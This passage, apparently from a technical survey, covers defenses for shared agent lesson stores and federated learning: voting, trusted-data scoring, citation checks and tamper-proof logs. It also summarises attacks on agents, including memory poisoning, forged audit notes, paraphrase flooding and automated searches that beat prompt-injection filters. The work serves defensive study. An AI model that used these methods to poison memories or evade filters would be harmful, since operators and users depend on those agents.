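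Sharma also shows how a minority can win if the system counts identical answers. Poisoned entries tend to produce the same wording each time, while honest answers vary, so two identical false answers can beat three true ones that are worded differently. He has a language model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and counts the labels instead. But if a judge can reliably recognise a malicious answer, the system could reject it without a vote, and for most lessons no such judge will be available.

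### Putting lessons to a vote

In the company's lesson store, the vote could be on the agent's next action. Suppose the agent has to change the table of orders and the store returns ten lessons. The agent considers the task with each lesson in a separate call and chooses from a short list: take a backup, start the migration, deploy the new code, or abstain if the lesson does not apply. If the agent chooses the backup in eight calls, starts the migration in one and abstains in one, an attacker would have to corrupt four lessons to prevent the backup.

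The same rule applies if some of the ten lessons are already corrupted. Undoing three replacements can change the lead by at most six, so with a lead of seven the agent would have made the same choice without the replacements. If the lead is too small, the agent can stop and ask a person.

A list of options is safer than keywords here. RobustRAG's program drops verbs and prepositions, so it would reduce both "Run migrations before deploying" and "Run migrations after deploying" to "migration".

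Voting on actions can help the honest outlier. If the task is to remove a field, lessons explicitly about adding fields should produce no vote, and the tenth agent's warning alone then decides the action. But lessons without that limit, such as "Run migrations before deploying", will produce votes against the warning. Even if no other lesson produces a vote, a lead of one vote gives no protection against a single corrupted lesson, so a store cannot certify advice that only one contributor has given.

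The certificate covers only a limited number of corrupted votes, so its value depends on what gets a vote. If the agent reads all of one operator's lessons in a single call, that operator has one vote however many lessons it submits. Separate votes can still depend on the same source. If four of the eight lessons in favour of a backup came from agents that had read the same web page, whoever controls that page could have reversed the result, even though the certificate tolerates three corrupted lessons. Grouping the lessons by recorded source would prevent this.

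The groups also have to be separate from the start. In ensemble federated learning, each model depends only on the clients in its own group. In a lesson store, honest agents that follow a poisoned lesson can write copies of it, which give it extra votes. A curator that merges lessons before storing them can spread one contributor's mistake to many entries. Reading the entries separately afterwards does not fix either problem.

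### Where voting fails

Voting doesn't help if most of the retrieved lessons are bad. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built a collection with 12 altered versions of every sound document, and the altered versions made up about 79% of what the system retrieved. They were simulating neglect rather than an attack, and some of their alterations left the correct answer in place. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B was 27% accurate when given only documents with false facts, compared with 98.6% with sound documents and 42.3% with no documents. An attacker who fills the retrieval list could do similar damage despite a vote. Xiang and colleagues recommend adding a defense at the retrieval stage, where both methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) operate.

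**Lessons that belong together.** Suppose a store holds two lessons, that migrating the orders table takes six hours and that the nightly backup locks this table at midnight. An agent needs both to work out that it should start the migration before 6 p.m. Reading lessons in pairs helps only if these two end up together, which happens one time in nine if the agent pairs ten lessons at random. Pairing also leaves five votes instead of ten, so even a unanimous result tolerates only two corrupted lessons instead of four. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

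Ten agents that each read a different lesson will probably write ten different long plans, so no plan would win a majority vote. The agents could instead vote on one step at a time, much as RobustRAG chooses one token at a time. But the whole plan is certified only if the winning choice at every step has a large enough lead. If each step has a 90% chance of this, independently of the others, a 20-step plan has about a 12% chance of being certified.

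RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as answering without a defense. The increase was less than tenfold because each call contained one passage instead of ten. An agent's calls would each also include the record of its session so far, which may be much longer than the lessons, so ten separate calls could use nearly ten times as much compute as one. With ten lessons, a session of 50 steps would need 500 calls. Voting only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, would be more practical.

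**Changed facts.** If the company replaces its migration tool, nine lessons about the old tool will outvote the first correct lesson about the new one. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) tested whether memory systems for conversational agents follow changed facts, reject poison and stay accurate on ordinary inputs. No existing system or defense was more robust overall than a memory manager without special training, because each improved on one task and got worse at another. A store could let older lessons expire or give recent ones more weight, but an attacker's lesson can be recent too.

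## Testing lessons on trusted tasks before admitting them

Robust aggregation rules compare contributions with each other, so they fail once most contributions are corrupted. A server that has some reliable data of its own can instead try out each contribution and measure whether the model gets better or worse.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and its error on the server's data is $(\theta-1)^2$. Two honest clients send +0.9 and +1.1, and three malicious ones each send +100. The median update is +100. But each honest update reduces the error from 1 to 0.01, while +100 raises it to 9,801. A server that averages the two updates that reduce the error most gets 1.0, even though most of the clients are malicious.

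### Scoring updates by their effect

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, developed this idea into an aggregation rule. The server gives each gradient $u$ the score

$$f_r(\theta) - f_r(\theta - \gamma u) - \rho\,\lVert u\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_r$ is the error on a small sample of trusted data, $\gamma$ is the step size, and the last term penalises large updates. It then discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. If $b$ is at least the number of malicious clients $f$, every update that remains scores at least as well as some honest one. The proof needs only one honest client.

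The server still has to choose $b$, the number of updates to discard, and discarding more updates than there are malicious clients raises the error bound. The bound contains the factor $(b-f+1)(n-f)/(n-b)^2$. With 12 malicious clients among 20, this factor is 0.125 if the server discards 12 updates and 2.5 if it discards 16.

Zeno draws its trusted sample only after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to the examples used to score it.

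Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, removed the need to choose $b$. Their server measures the error of each client's model on trusted data, splits the errors into a low and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. In one test, five of ten clients trained on reversed labels. These are the average accuracies after the attack began:

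| Rule | CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Error on trusted data | 64.9% | 98.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 48.7% |
| Median | 33.2% | 41.3% |
| Mean | 31.8% | 36.7% |

Krum's guarantee does not cover five attackers among ten clients, so its failure on digits was expected. The test was also easy for the new method because the attacks were simple, all clients had the same kind of data, and the server held about as many trusted photographs as each client did. If honest clients had different data, those with unusual examples could easily end up in the high-error group.

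### Trusting a direction

FLTrust needs much less trusted data. In this method, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains on about 100 clean examples, the root dataset, in every round. This gives it an update of its own, $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ receives a trust score

$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big),$$

so an update that points away from the server's counts for nothing. The server then rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. Rescaling prevents model replacement, since a client gains nothing by multiplying its update by 100.

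The root dataset is too small to train a good model. On handwritten digits, a model trained on it alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. It was still good enough for judging the clients. Across six datasets with 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most four percentage points higher than the error of plain averaging without an attack. Backdoors planted by scaled updates succeeded at most 3% of the time. Even when an attacker knew the full system, controlled 60% of the clients, and designed the attack against FLTrust, the error on digits was 4%, the same as without an attack.

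A theorem also bounds the error for any number of malicious clients, but the bound is too loose to be informative for such small root datasets. Its error term contains a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2d\ln 6/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. For a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is about 189. The evidence that a small root dataset is enough therefore comes from the experiments, and later attacks have weakened it.

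A trust score depends only on an update's direction, and a model with many parameters gives an attacker many directions to choose from. An update with a cosine of 0.3 to the server's still has 95% of its length at right angles to it. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) reports malicious updates that aligned with the server's at least as well as honest ones did, so FLTrust gave them at least as much weight. Without this disguise, the same attacks often received a score of zero. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes an attack that pushes in one direction throughout training. Its updates kept large trust scores in many rounds, and the damage accumulated.

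### When clients grade the lessons

Testing is better suited to lessons than comparing them with each other. The curator can run an agent on the same tasks with and without a lesson and see how the results differ. This test requires no embedding, and it doesn't matter how many contributors support the lesson or how they word it.

FedSkillGit tests its shared skill document in this way and publishes a new version only if the clients' average score does not fall. All ten clients take part in the test, including those that proposed no edits, and each returns only its success rate. Lan and colleagues say in their abstract that the score has to improve, but the rule in their method also accepts a tie.

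In Zeno and FLTrust, the server owns the trusted data. In FedSkillGit, the clients own the tasks and report the results, so a dishonest client can submit a harmful edit and then lie about the test. In the earlier example, a single false score of 1.00 caused a document with a true score of 0.68 to be published. The false score also raises the threshold for later versions. The recorded average is now 0.712, so a version that truly scores 0.70 everywhere will fail, even though it is better than the current one.

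One client can block an improvement just as easily. Suppose the current score is 0.70 and a new version scores 0.75 for nine of ten clients. If the tenth reports zero, the average is 0.675 and the server rejects the version. FedSkillGit stops after two rejections in a row, so one client can end the process by falsely reporting zero twice. Taking the median would prevent both tricks, but the test would again depend on an honest majority.

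The server also accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole, so an edit that lowers the score by two points can pass if the other edits in that candidate raise it by three.

### How many tasks a reliable test needs

In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues propose a gate that each client runs for itself, on its own held-out tasks. A client that lies about the results harms only itself. The client starts with its local agent and considers $m$ candidate lessons one at a time. It keeps a lesson only if the agent's average score rises by at least $2e$, where

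$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of test tasks and $\eta$ is the accepted risk that the lessons make the agent worse.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1 differs from the true average by more than $e$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2ne^2)$. Each of the $m$ lessons can be admitted or left out, so the client could end up with any of $2^m$ agents. The probability that at least one agent's estimate is off by more than $e$ is at most $2^m \cdot 2\exp(-2ne^2)$. Setting this bound equal to $\eta$ and solving for $e$ gives the formula. The gate requires a gain of $2e$ because the score without the lesson may be too low by $e$ and the score with it too high by $e$.

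For ten lessons, a 5% risk and 100 tasks,

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 2.996}{200}} \approx 0.23,$$

so a lesson must raise the measured success rate by 46 percentage points. The requirement falls only with the square root of the number of tasks:

| Candidate lessons | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 8,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 46 points | 15 points | 5 points |
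| 100 | impossible (121 points) | 38 points | 13 points |

Few useful lessons would pass a test on 100 tasks. FedSkillGit's entire shared document beat isolated learning by at most 10.1 points. To admit lessons that each gain five points, a client with ten candidates needs about 8,500 tasks. It has to run each task once with the original agent and once with each candidate lesson, for a total of about 93,500 runs.

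Yang and colleagues recommend filtering the lessons first or testing them in batches. If the client tests all ten as a single candidate, about 3,500 tasks are enough to detect a gain of five points, but the batch can then pass with one harmful lesson among nine good ones. If the client tests lessons one at a time, the gate might reject both the lesson on the six-hour migration and the one on the midnight backup, because they are useful only together.

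Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation in scores, so a less cautious test would need fewer tasks. Comparing the two agents task by task should also reduce the number needed, since most lessons change the outcome of only a few tasks. But the formula assumes that the lessons were written without knowledge of the test results. An attacker who can see a lesson fail and revise it gets another chance to pass with each revision, so the client eventually needs new tasks.

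### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a lesson raises the success rate by six points but makes the agent delete a customer table once in 10,000 tasks. The deletions lower the average by only 0.01 points, so the client with 8,500 tasks would probably admit the lesson. That client has a 57% chance of seeing a deletion, compared with 1% for a client with 100 tasks, and any deletion it saw would count as just one more failed task in the average.

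The gate would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, and more than two billion to detect a difference of 0.01 points in the average. A company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day would see a deletion about every ten days.

A curator should therefore not rely on the average success rate alone. It can run the tests on copies of real systems and reject any lesson that causes serious damage there, even if the lesson raises the success rate. It can also choose tasks to suit the lesson. For example, if a lesson makes an exception for tables with a certain name, the curator can test it on a table with that name.

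This does not work for the entry that leaves out the backup, because that entry contains no suspicious condition. To catch it, the curator needs a test in which the migration fails and the agent has to restore the data.

### Correct in one case and harmful in others

A lesson can also pass every check on the case it came from. In *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary user who gives an agent unusual problems with correct solutions. The solutions use methods that rarely work on other problems, and each comes with a warning of severe consequences if the agent does not use the method. The agent finds that the solution is correct and turns it into a general rule.

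With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59% of mathematics problems, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks that required tools. One agent's success rate fell from 93% to 39% in mathematics and from 86% to 45% in medicine. On tool tasks, the main effect was extra work, with the average number of steps rising from 1.2 to 2.8. An OpenClaw agent running the newer GPT-5.4 fell further in mathematics, from 99% to 29%, but less in medicine, from 93% to 69%.

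The attack succeeded on only 15% of mathematics problems when it used correct solutions without the warnings. It was also weak when the agent reflected on a few of the attacker's cases among many normal ones. Mixing in normal cases may give little protection in a lesson store that distils each session separately, because the attacker's session then contains no normal cases to compare with.

Replaying the original task cannot catch these lessons, because they work there. Testing them on ordinary tasks can, since a fall of 54 points would be obvious in a test of 100 mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that an agent look for a wider range of test cases before it turns an experience into a rule. The rare deletion needs a different test from the OEP rules, one that reproduces the exact conditions under which the deletion occurs.

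### Who supplies the tasks

In federated learning, the operator can often obtain trusted data cheaply. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked its employees to type with Gboard. They also suggest hiring people to label images of digits. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider had already trained its model on clean images before clients joined, so it could keep 1,000 of those images as a root dataset.

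FLTrust also needs a root dataset that does not differ too much from the clients' data overall. When Mouri and colleagues took a larger share of the root examples from a single class, FLTrust became less accurate without an attack and more vulnerable to attack.

Trusted tasks for agents take more work to prepare than labelled digits. Each one needs a working environment, such as a copy of a database, and a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded. The company could build them from its own past migrations, whose outcomes it knows. It should choose the tasks itself, since contributors could supply ones that favour their own lessons. Like Zeno's server, it should draw the test tasks at random after the lessons have arrived. A contributor who knew them in advance could write a lesson that contains the answers.

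Past migrations may not cover every kind of work. If none of them removed a field, the tenth agent's warning has no measurable effect. A gate that requires a gain will reject the warning, as Krum would, though for a different reason. FedSkillGit's rule would admit it, along with any harmful lesson the tasks don't cover. The curator can avoid this choice by writing a new task for each lesson that no existing task exercises, but then it must understand what the lesson is for.

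Tasks also go out of date. After the company replaces its migration tool, old lessons will keep passing tests built on the old tool, and the first correct lesson about the new one may fail them. The company has to update the tests whenever its systems change and retest the lessons already in the store.

### Checking the evidence when a lesson is used

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, leaves much of the checking until an agent is about to use a lesson. Its agents store each memory with citations to specific lines of code (GitHub, 2026, *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*). For example, one agent noticed that three files had to contain the same version number, and stored this rule with the location of the number in each file. An agent that later receives the memory first reads those lines in the current code. If they contradict the memory, the agent is supposed to store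 a correction. If they support it and the memory is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.

GitHub considered a separate service to remove duplicates, settle conflicts and delete outdated entries, but decided it would be complex and costly, whereas checking a citation takes only a few simple read operations. Memories also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's announcement of the public preview (2026). According to VS Code's documentation, an agent can vote for a memory it has verified and against one that is outdated.

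The system is widely used. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) reports that it has been on by default for individual subscribers to two paid plans since March 2026. In a trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not.

GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents noticed the contradictions in every test case and corrected the memories. This is encouraging, but a careful attacker would cite real lines that seem to support the false lesson. GitHub does not report testing this.

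A citation can also support a fact without supporting the advice drawn from it. The three files show that the version numbers match today, but not that they have to match. A rule like those in OEP could cite real code in which its method works. Each agent that checked the citation and found the rule useful would then renew the rule, so the 28-day limit would not remove it.

Access rules reduce this risk. Only actions by people with permission to change a repository can create memories about it, and the memories stay within that repository. But someone with that permission could plant a misleading comment in the code and cite it as evidence.

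For a lesson store, such checks may be most useful for showing where a lesson applies. Operator A's advice that an interrupted migration is safe to run again was right for a tool that undoes unfinished changes. If the lesson names the setting responsible, an agent at operator B can look up that setting in its own system and ignore the advice if the setting differs. This requires no vote or large set of test tasks, and the check stays current when B changes its tool. But B's agent cannot open A's private code to see whether the sessions behind the lesson took place, while a Copilot agent can always read the lines that a memory cites.

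## Filters facing attackers who know the filter

GitHub has not reported testing its citation check against false memories designed to pass it. That matters because Krum and the trimmed mean withstood reversed labels but failed against adaptive attacks, whose designers knew the aggregation rule. Testing a defense only on attacks that predate it leaves its strength unknown.

### From altered images to prompt injection

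Much of the evidence for this comes from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Hardly any proposed defense came with an adaptive test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. They chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

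Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. One defense, for example, made the network's output jump at the slightest change in the input. This hides the gradient that the usual attacks follow, but the adversarial examples still exist, and another search method can find them. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack worked on all 13 defenses. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack.

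Research on language models went through the same cycle. In early 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defenses with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them.

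One of their methods was an automated search. A language model proposes a wording, the defended agent runs, a second model scores the outcome, and the first model revises its best attempts, up to 800 times. Four of the defenses were filters, separate programs that flag suspicious text. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
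|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard was the strongest of the four filters and stopped every fixed attack, but the search got past it in 71% of cases. Using it also meant losing nearly half of the agent's ordinary work. The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker may not.

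Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely even without a filter, and the search still beat it in 75% of cases.

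### Filters for agent memory

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers among lines of reasoning. The agent retrieves several memories, four in most of the tests, and reasons separately about how each one bears on the task. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, then drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It keeps the rejected chains so the agent can revise a later plan that resembles one of them.

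*A-MemGuard* tests its defense on attacks that already existed. Against AgentPoison, which writes records directly into memory, the defense cut the retrieval of poisoned records in a hospital-records agent from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack's final success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The paper, published at ICML in 2026, claims a reduction of over 95%, which fits the retrieval figures but not the final success rates. Against MINJA, which attacks through ordinary queries, the defense cut the attack's success rate on exam questions from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini.

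Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. But the fraction that matters is the one among the few memories the agent retrieves, and an attacker can raise it by submitting paraphrases. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that attacks on A-MemGuard succeeded in 36.0% of cases with three paraphrased copies and 68.1% with five, because the copies became the consensus. A lone memory has no others to be compared with, so the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

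The filter also rejects much honest material. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the filter's official code on hospital records with a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini. The filter flagged 72 to 81% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the tenth agent's warning about removing fields would have little chance of getting through.

A test with fixed attacks can favour the weaker of two defenses. Sharma compared his method of random draws with a simple consensus check, which discards the answer based on memory if it differs from the answer the model gives without memory. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of trials against the consensus check and 8.0% against his method. But only his method has a proven limit, and Sharma expects the consensus check to do worse against an attacker who adapts.

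In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das detect poison using information about how entries arrived. Their detector flags a batch of retrieved entries that share writers, were written in a burst, or come from the same context. A language model judges only the borderline batches. In tests of 12 attacks across 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets, the median share of poison detected was 100%, compared with 30% for the language model alone. The language model's threshold is guaranteed to wrongly flag at most about 8.2% of harmless batches, provided they resemble the batches used to set it.

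That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. An attacker who knows the signals can spread entries over unrelated accounts and several weeks to avoid them. The company's agents might also trigger the detector without any attack, since many of them would write about the same outage on the same afternoon.

Entries that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. *MemIncept* presents an attack that plants several ordinary-looking records, which jointly lead the agent to a wrong decision. It reports that the attack had success comparable to using openly malicious records, and that filters and people had difficulty spotting the entries. The benchmark *MemPoison* likewise found that checks at admission mainly catch entries that are harmful by themselves, and that no single type of defense was sufficient.

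### Poison with a perfect trust score

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil and colleagues give each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combines a language model's assessment with checks for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases. The system stores only memories with high scores and lowers their scores as they age.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave every one of them a score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned, and because the scores were identical, a higher threshold could not have separated them from the 28 harmless entries. The attacks were not even adaptive, and the poisoned entries contained a marker word that one of the checks was supposed to catch.

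The same paper found that MINJA succeeded less often when the agent already had some memories. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Six earlier memories, two of them about the targeted patient, reduced this to about 6% and 0%. Success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the attacker made four queries instead of two and the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three.

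Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but they tested only one pair of patients and one question, and did not tailor the attack to the fuller memory. Their inference is plausible for an attacker who doesn't adapt. However, the agent chose memories by counting the letters that differ from the query, so an attacker who knew this could word the poison to resemble the victim's question.

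### Checking the event instead of the text

An agent's memory may record that the agent has already carried out a safety step, such as validating a source. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that forges such records so that the agent skips the step. Part of the paper's proposed defense, SENTINEL, scores each memory entry's text for suspicious signals, including certain phrases and numerical claims.

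Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, rebuilt this text detector and gave a language model its list of signals. They asked the model for short notes that avoided the signals but still convinced the agent. With both GPT models, the first request produced notes that worked. They also tested a separate set of forgeries that they had reworded by hand:

| Agent's model | Forgery | No defense | Text detector | Check of the event |
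|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | Reworded | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reworded | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The detector was perfect against the original forgeries but useless once they were reworded. It also made agents repeat a third of the safety steps they could legitimately have skipped, because genuine audit notes use the same words as forgeries. A detector of unusual entries did little better, and 85% of reworded forgeries succeeded against GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim did not reproduce the parts of SENTINEL that track where entries come from, so their result applies only to the text detector.

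The last column is their own defense. Trusted code keeps a log of the safety steps that the agent has actually carried out. Each record $i$ contains the action $a_i$, its subject $x_i$, the step number $s_i$, and a code

$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1}),$$

which anyone can compute from the record and the previous code $m_{i-1}$, but only with the secret key $k$. An attacker without the key can neither add a record nor alter one without breaking the chain. When the agent wants to skip a step, the system looks for a record of that step for that subject. If it finds none, it carries out the step.

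Rewording cannot defeat this check, because the check never reads the memory. The result of 0 in 300 follows from the design as long as the log is sound. But the check protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the log, so it does not stop a false memory that leads the agent to some other harmful action. An old record also permits skipping forever, even if the source has since changed, unless the developer adds an expiry date. An attacker who obtains the key can forge the log. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers three models and three scenarios.

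Such a check could help protect the company's database. If the system refuses to start a migration until its log shows a recent backup, the entry that leaves out the backup can do much less harm. The check can't determine whether to migrate before or after deploying, because the log only records what happened. It also works poorly between companies, because a malicious operator controls its own agents' log and key and can record sessions that never took place.

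*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for poison that reaches the agent indirectly, for example through a summary. Scoring the content for trustworthiness let 68% of these attacks through. A fixed rule about which origins may authorise an action let none through and blocked no legitimate actions. The rule's designers ran this test themselves, so the rule still needs to be tested by an independent attacker.

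### Whether text filters must fail too

The failure of numeric filters predicts the failure of text filters only if the same causes are at work. The argument has four premises.

*The attacker controls what the filter checks.* In federated learning, a malicious client chooses its update, and in a shared lesson store, a malicious contributor chooses the words of its lesson. This is true of text detectors and trust scores, and partly true of MemShield, because attackers choose when to write and from which account. It is not true of a filter that checks a log attackers cannot write to.

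*Some harmful contributions look like honest ones.* In federated learning, harmful updates can fall within the spread of honest updates. Dash and colleagues make a similar argument about false facts and invented successes in text. Rahman and Kim measured the overlap in notes: their detector gave genuine notes familiarity scores of 0.111 to 0.286 and forged notes scores of 0.100 to 0.294.

An attacker who knows the filter can find poisoned lessons that pass it. The stronger evidence for this is how few attempts the searches needed in tests by Nasr and colleagues, typically between 13 and 110 across the models and defenses tested. The search seems easier with the numeric updates of federated learning, because the attacker can calculate the best update directly, whereas Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable for text. But text can be worded in many ways. A sentence with ten words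 that each have three options has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions. That count is weak evidence by itself, since most versions may be useless to an attacker whose lesson has to pass the filter, match the victim's task and persuade the agent.

An attacker may need several attempts to get past a filter, and a lesson store may have an advantage over federated learning in limiting them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents over several rounds, and 0 to 1% of first attempts succeeded. A store could keep its filter secret, delay its decisions, limit submissions and ban accounts after a rejection.

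Keeping the defense secret helped only modestly in one case that Nasr and colleagues examined. The defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. If a filter is public, an attacker can also practise on a copy and submit only an attack that gets through.

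A per-account rate limit is weaker against an attacker who has many accounts. With one submission per account per day, the 46 attempts that PIGuard typically withstood would take one account more than six weeks, but an attacker with ten accounts could make them in five days. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts will probably let through at least one of 100 independent attempts, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

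These advantages weaken further when honest agents relay the poison. If 600 of them each submit a paraphrase of the same false page, a filter that catches 99% of the paraphrases still admits six.

The failure of numeric filters is a good reason to distrust text filters, but it doesn't prove that text filters fail. Direct tests on text are stronger evidence, and they mostly support this distrust. Filters can still stop careless attackers and slow down careful ones, so they are worth using if they don't reject too many lessons from honest agents.

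### What an adequate test would contain

A defense should be tested against an attacker who knows it and has time to study it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for testing systems that check an agent's actions in this way. The attacker knows the policy, forges any records of origin it can influence, and tries to persuade people to approve harmful actions. The protocol also measures the tasks completed, the number of approval requests and the added computing time, because a defense could stop every attack by blocking everything.

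Testing a defense against one adaptive attack is not enough. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested instructions that tell an assistant to reject attempts to write to its memory. They worked well with some models, but were brittle with others and under an adaptive version of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise designers to find the part the whole defense depends on and attack it as simply as possible. Nasr and colleagues recommend adding human attackers who are given full details of the defense, and checking successful attacks by hand, because models that grade attacks are themselves easy to fool.

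Tests of the company's lesson store should include an attacker who submits slowly from many accounts, one who plants several lessons that are harmful only together, and one who controls a web page but has no account. The store should already hold a realistic number of honest lessons on the subjects under attack. The testers should record how often poison enters the store, how often agents retrieve it and how often they act on it, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. They should also submit correct but unusual lessons, such as the tenth agent's warning, and count how many the filter rejects.

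## Removing poisoned contributions after discovery

Some poison will get past any filter, so the operator of a lesson store needs a way to clean up. If the company discovers that the migration entry with no backup step has been in its store for a month, it has three tasks. Deleting the contribution means removing the entry, which can take a second but doesn't accomplish the other two tasks. Deleting its influence means bringing the store to the state it would be in if the entry had never arrived. Undoing actions means finding the databases that agents migrated without a backup and repairing any damage.

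### Blaming the store or the model

Before removing a poisoned entry, the operator has to realise that the store caused the failure. Engineers who see an agent misbehave tend to suspect the model and retrain it. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 failures caused by a poisoned entry in a shared store. An existing method for tracing failures through session logs attributed all 64 to the model. Retraining would have left the entry in place, and the failures would have returned.

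Ahad and colleagues prove that session logs alone cannot show whether the store or the model is at fault, because a badly trained model with a clean store could produce the same logs. The operator can learn more by running the task again without the suspected entries. The researchers' counterfactual test identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases, with no false alarms. All 64 cases had the same true cause, though, so they don't show how well the test works when the model is at fault.

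### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

In federated learning, honest clients' updates can weaken a backdoor once the attacker has left, as happened in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) confirms that earlier backdoors often disappeared once the attacker stopped sending poisoned updates, and shows how to make them last. The attack targets parameters that change little during training, so honest updates are slow to erase the attacker's changes. Across ten language and image tasks, this could make backdoors last twice as long as the best earlier ones. An operator therefore cannot count on a backdoor fading by itself.

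A written lesson doesn't fade at all, and a false one on a rare subject may go uncorrected for years.

### Rebuilding a model from saved updates

Subtracting the malicious update from the current model does not restore the model that honest clients alone would have produced. If the attacker took part in round 10, the honest clients in round 11 trained a model that already contained the backdoor, so their updates depend on it too. The sure remedy is to retrain from the beginning without the malicious clients, but this requires every honest client to repeat its work.

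Two methods reduce that work by using updates that the server has saved. In FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues published in 2021, the server keeps the clients' updates from every few rounds. To remove a client, it returns to an early model and has the remaining clients train briefly for each saved round. It then combines each client's new update $\hat\Delta_k$ with the saved one, $\Delta_k$:

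$$\lVert\Delta_k\rVert \cdot \frac{\hat\Delta_k}{\lVert\hat\Delta_k\rVert} .$$

The server combines the direction of the new update with the length of the saved one. If it saved updates from every second round and the clients now train for half as long in each round, rebuilding takes a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

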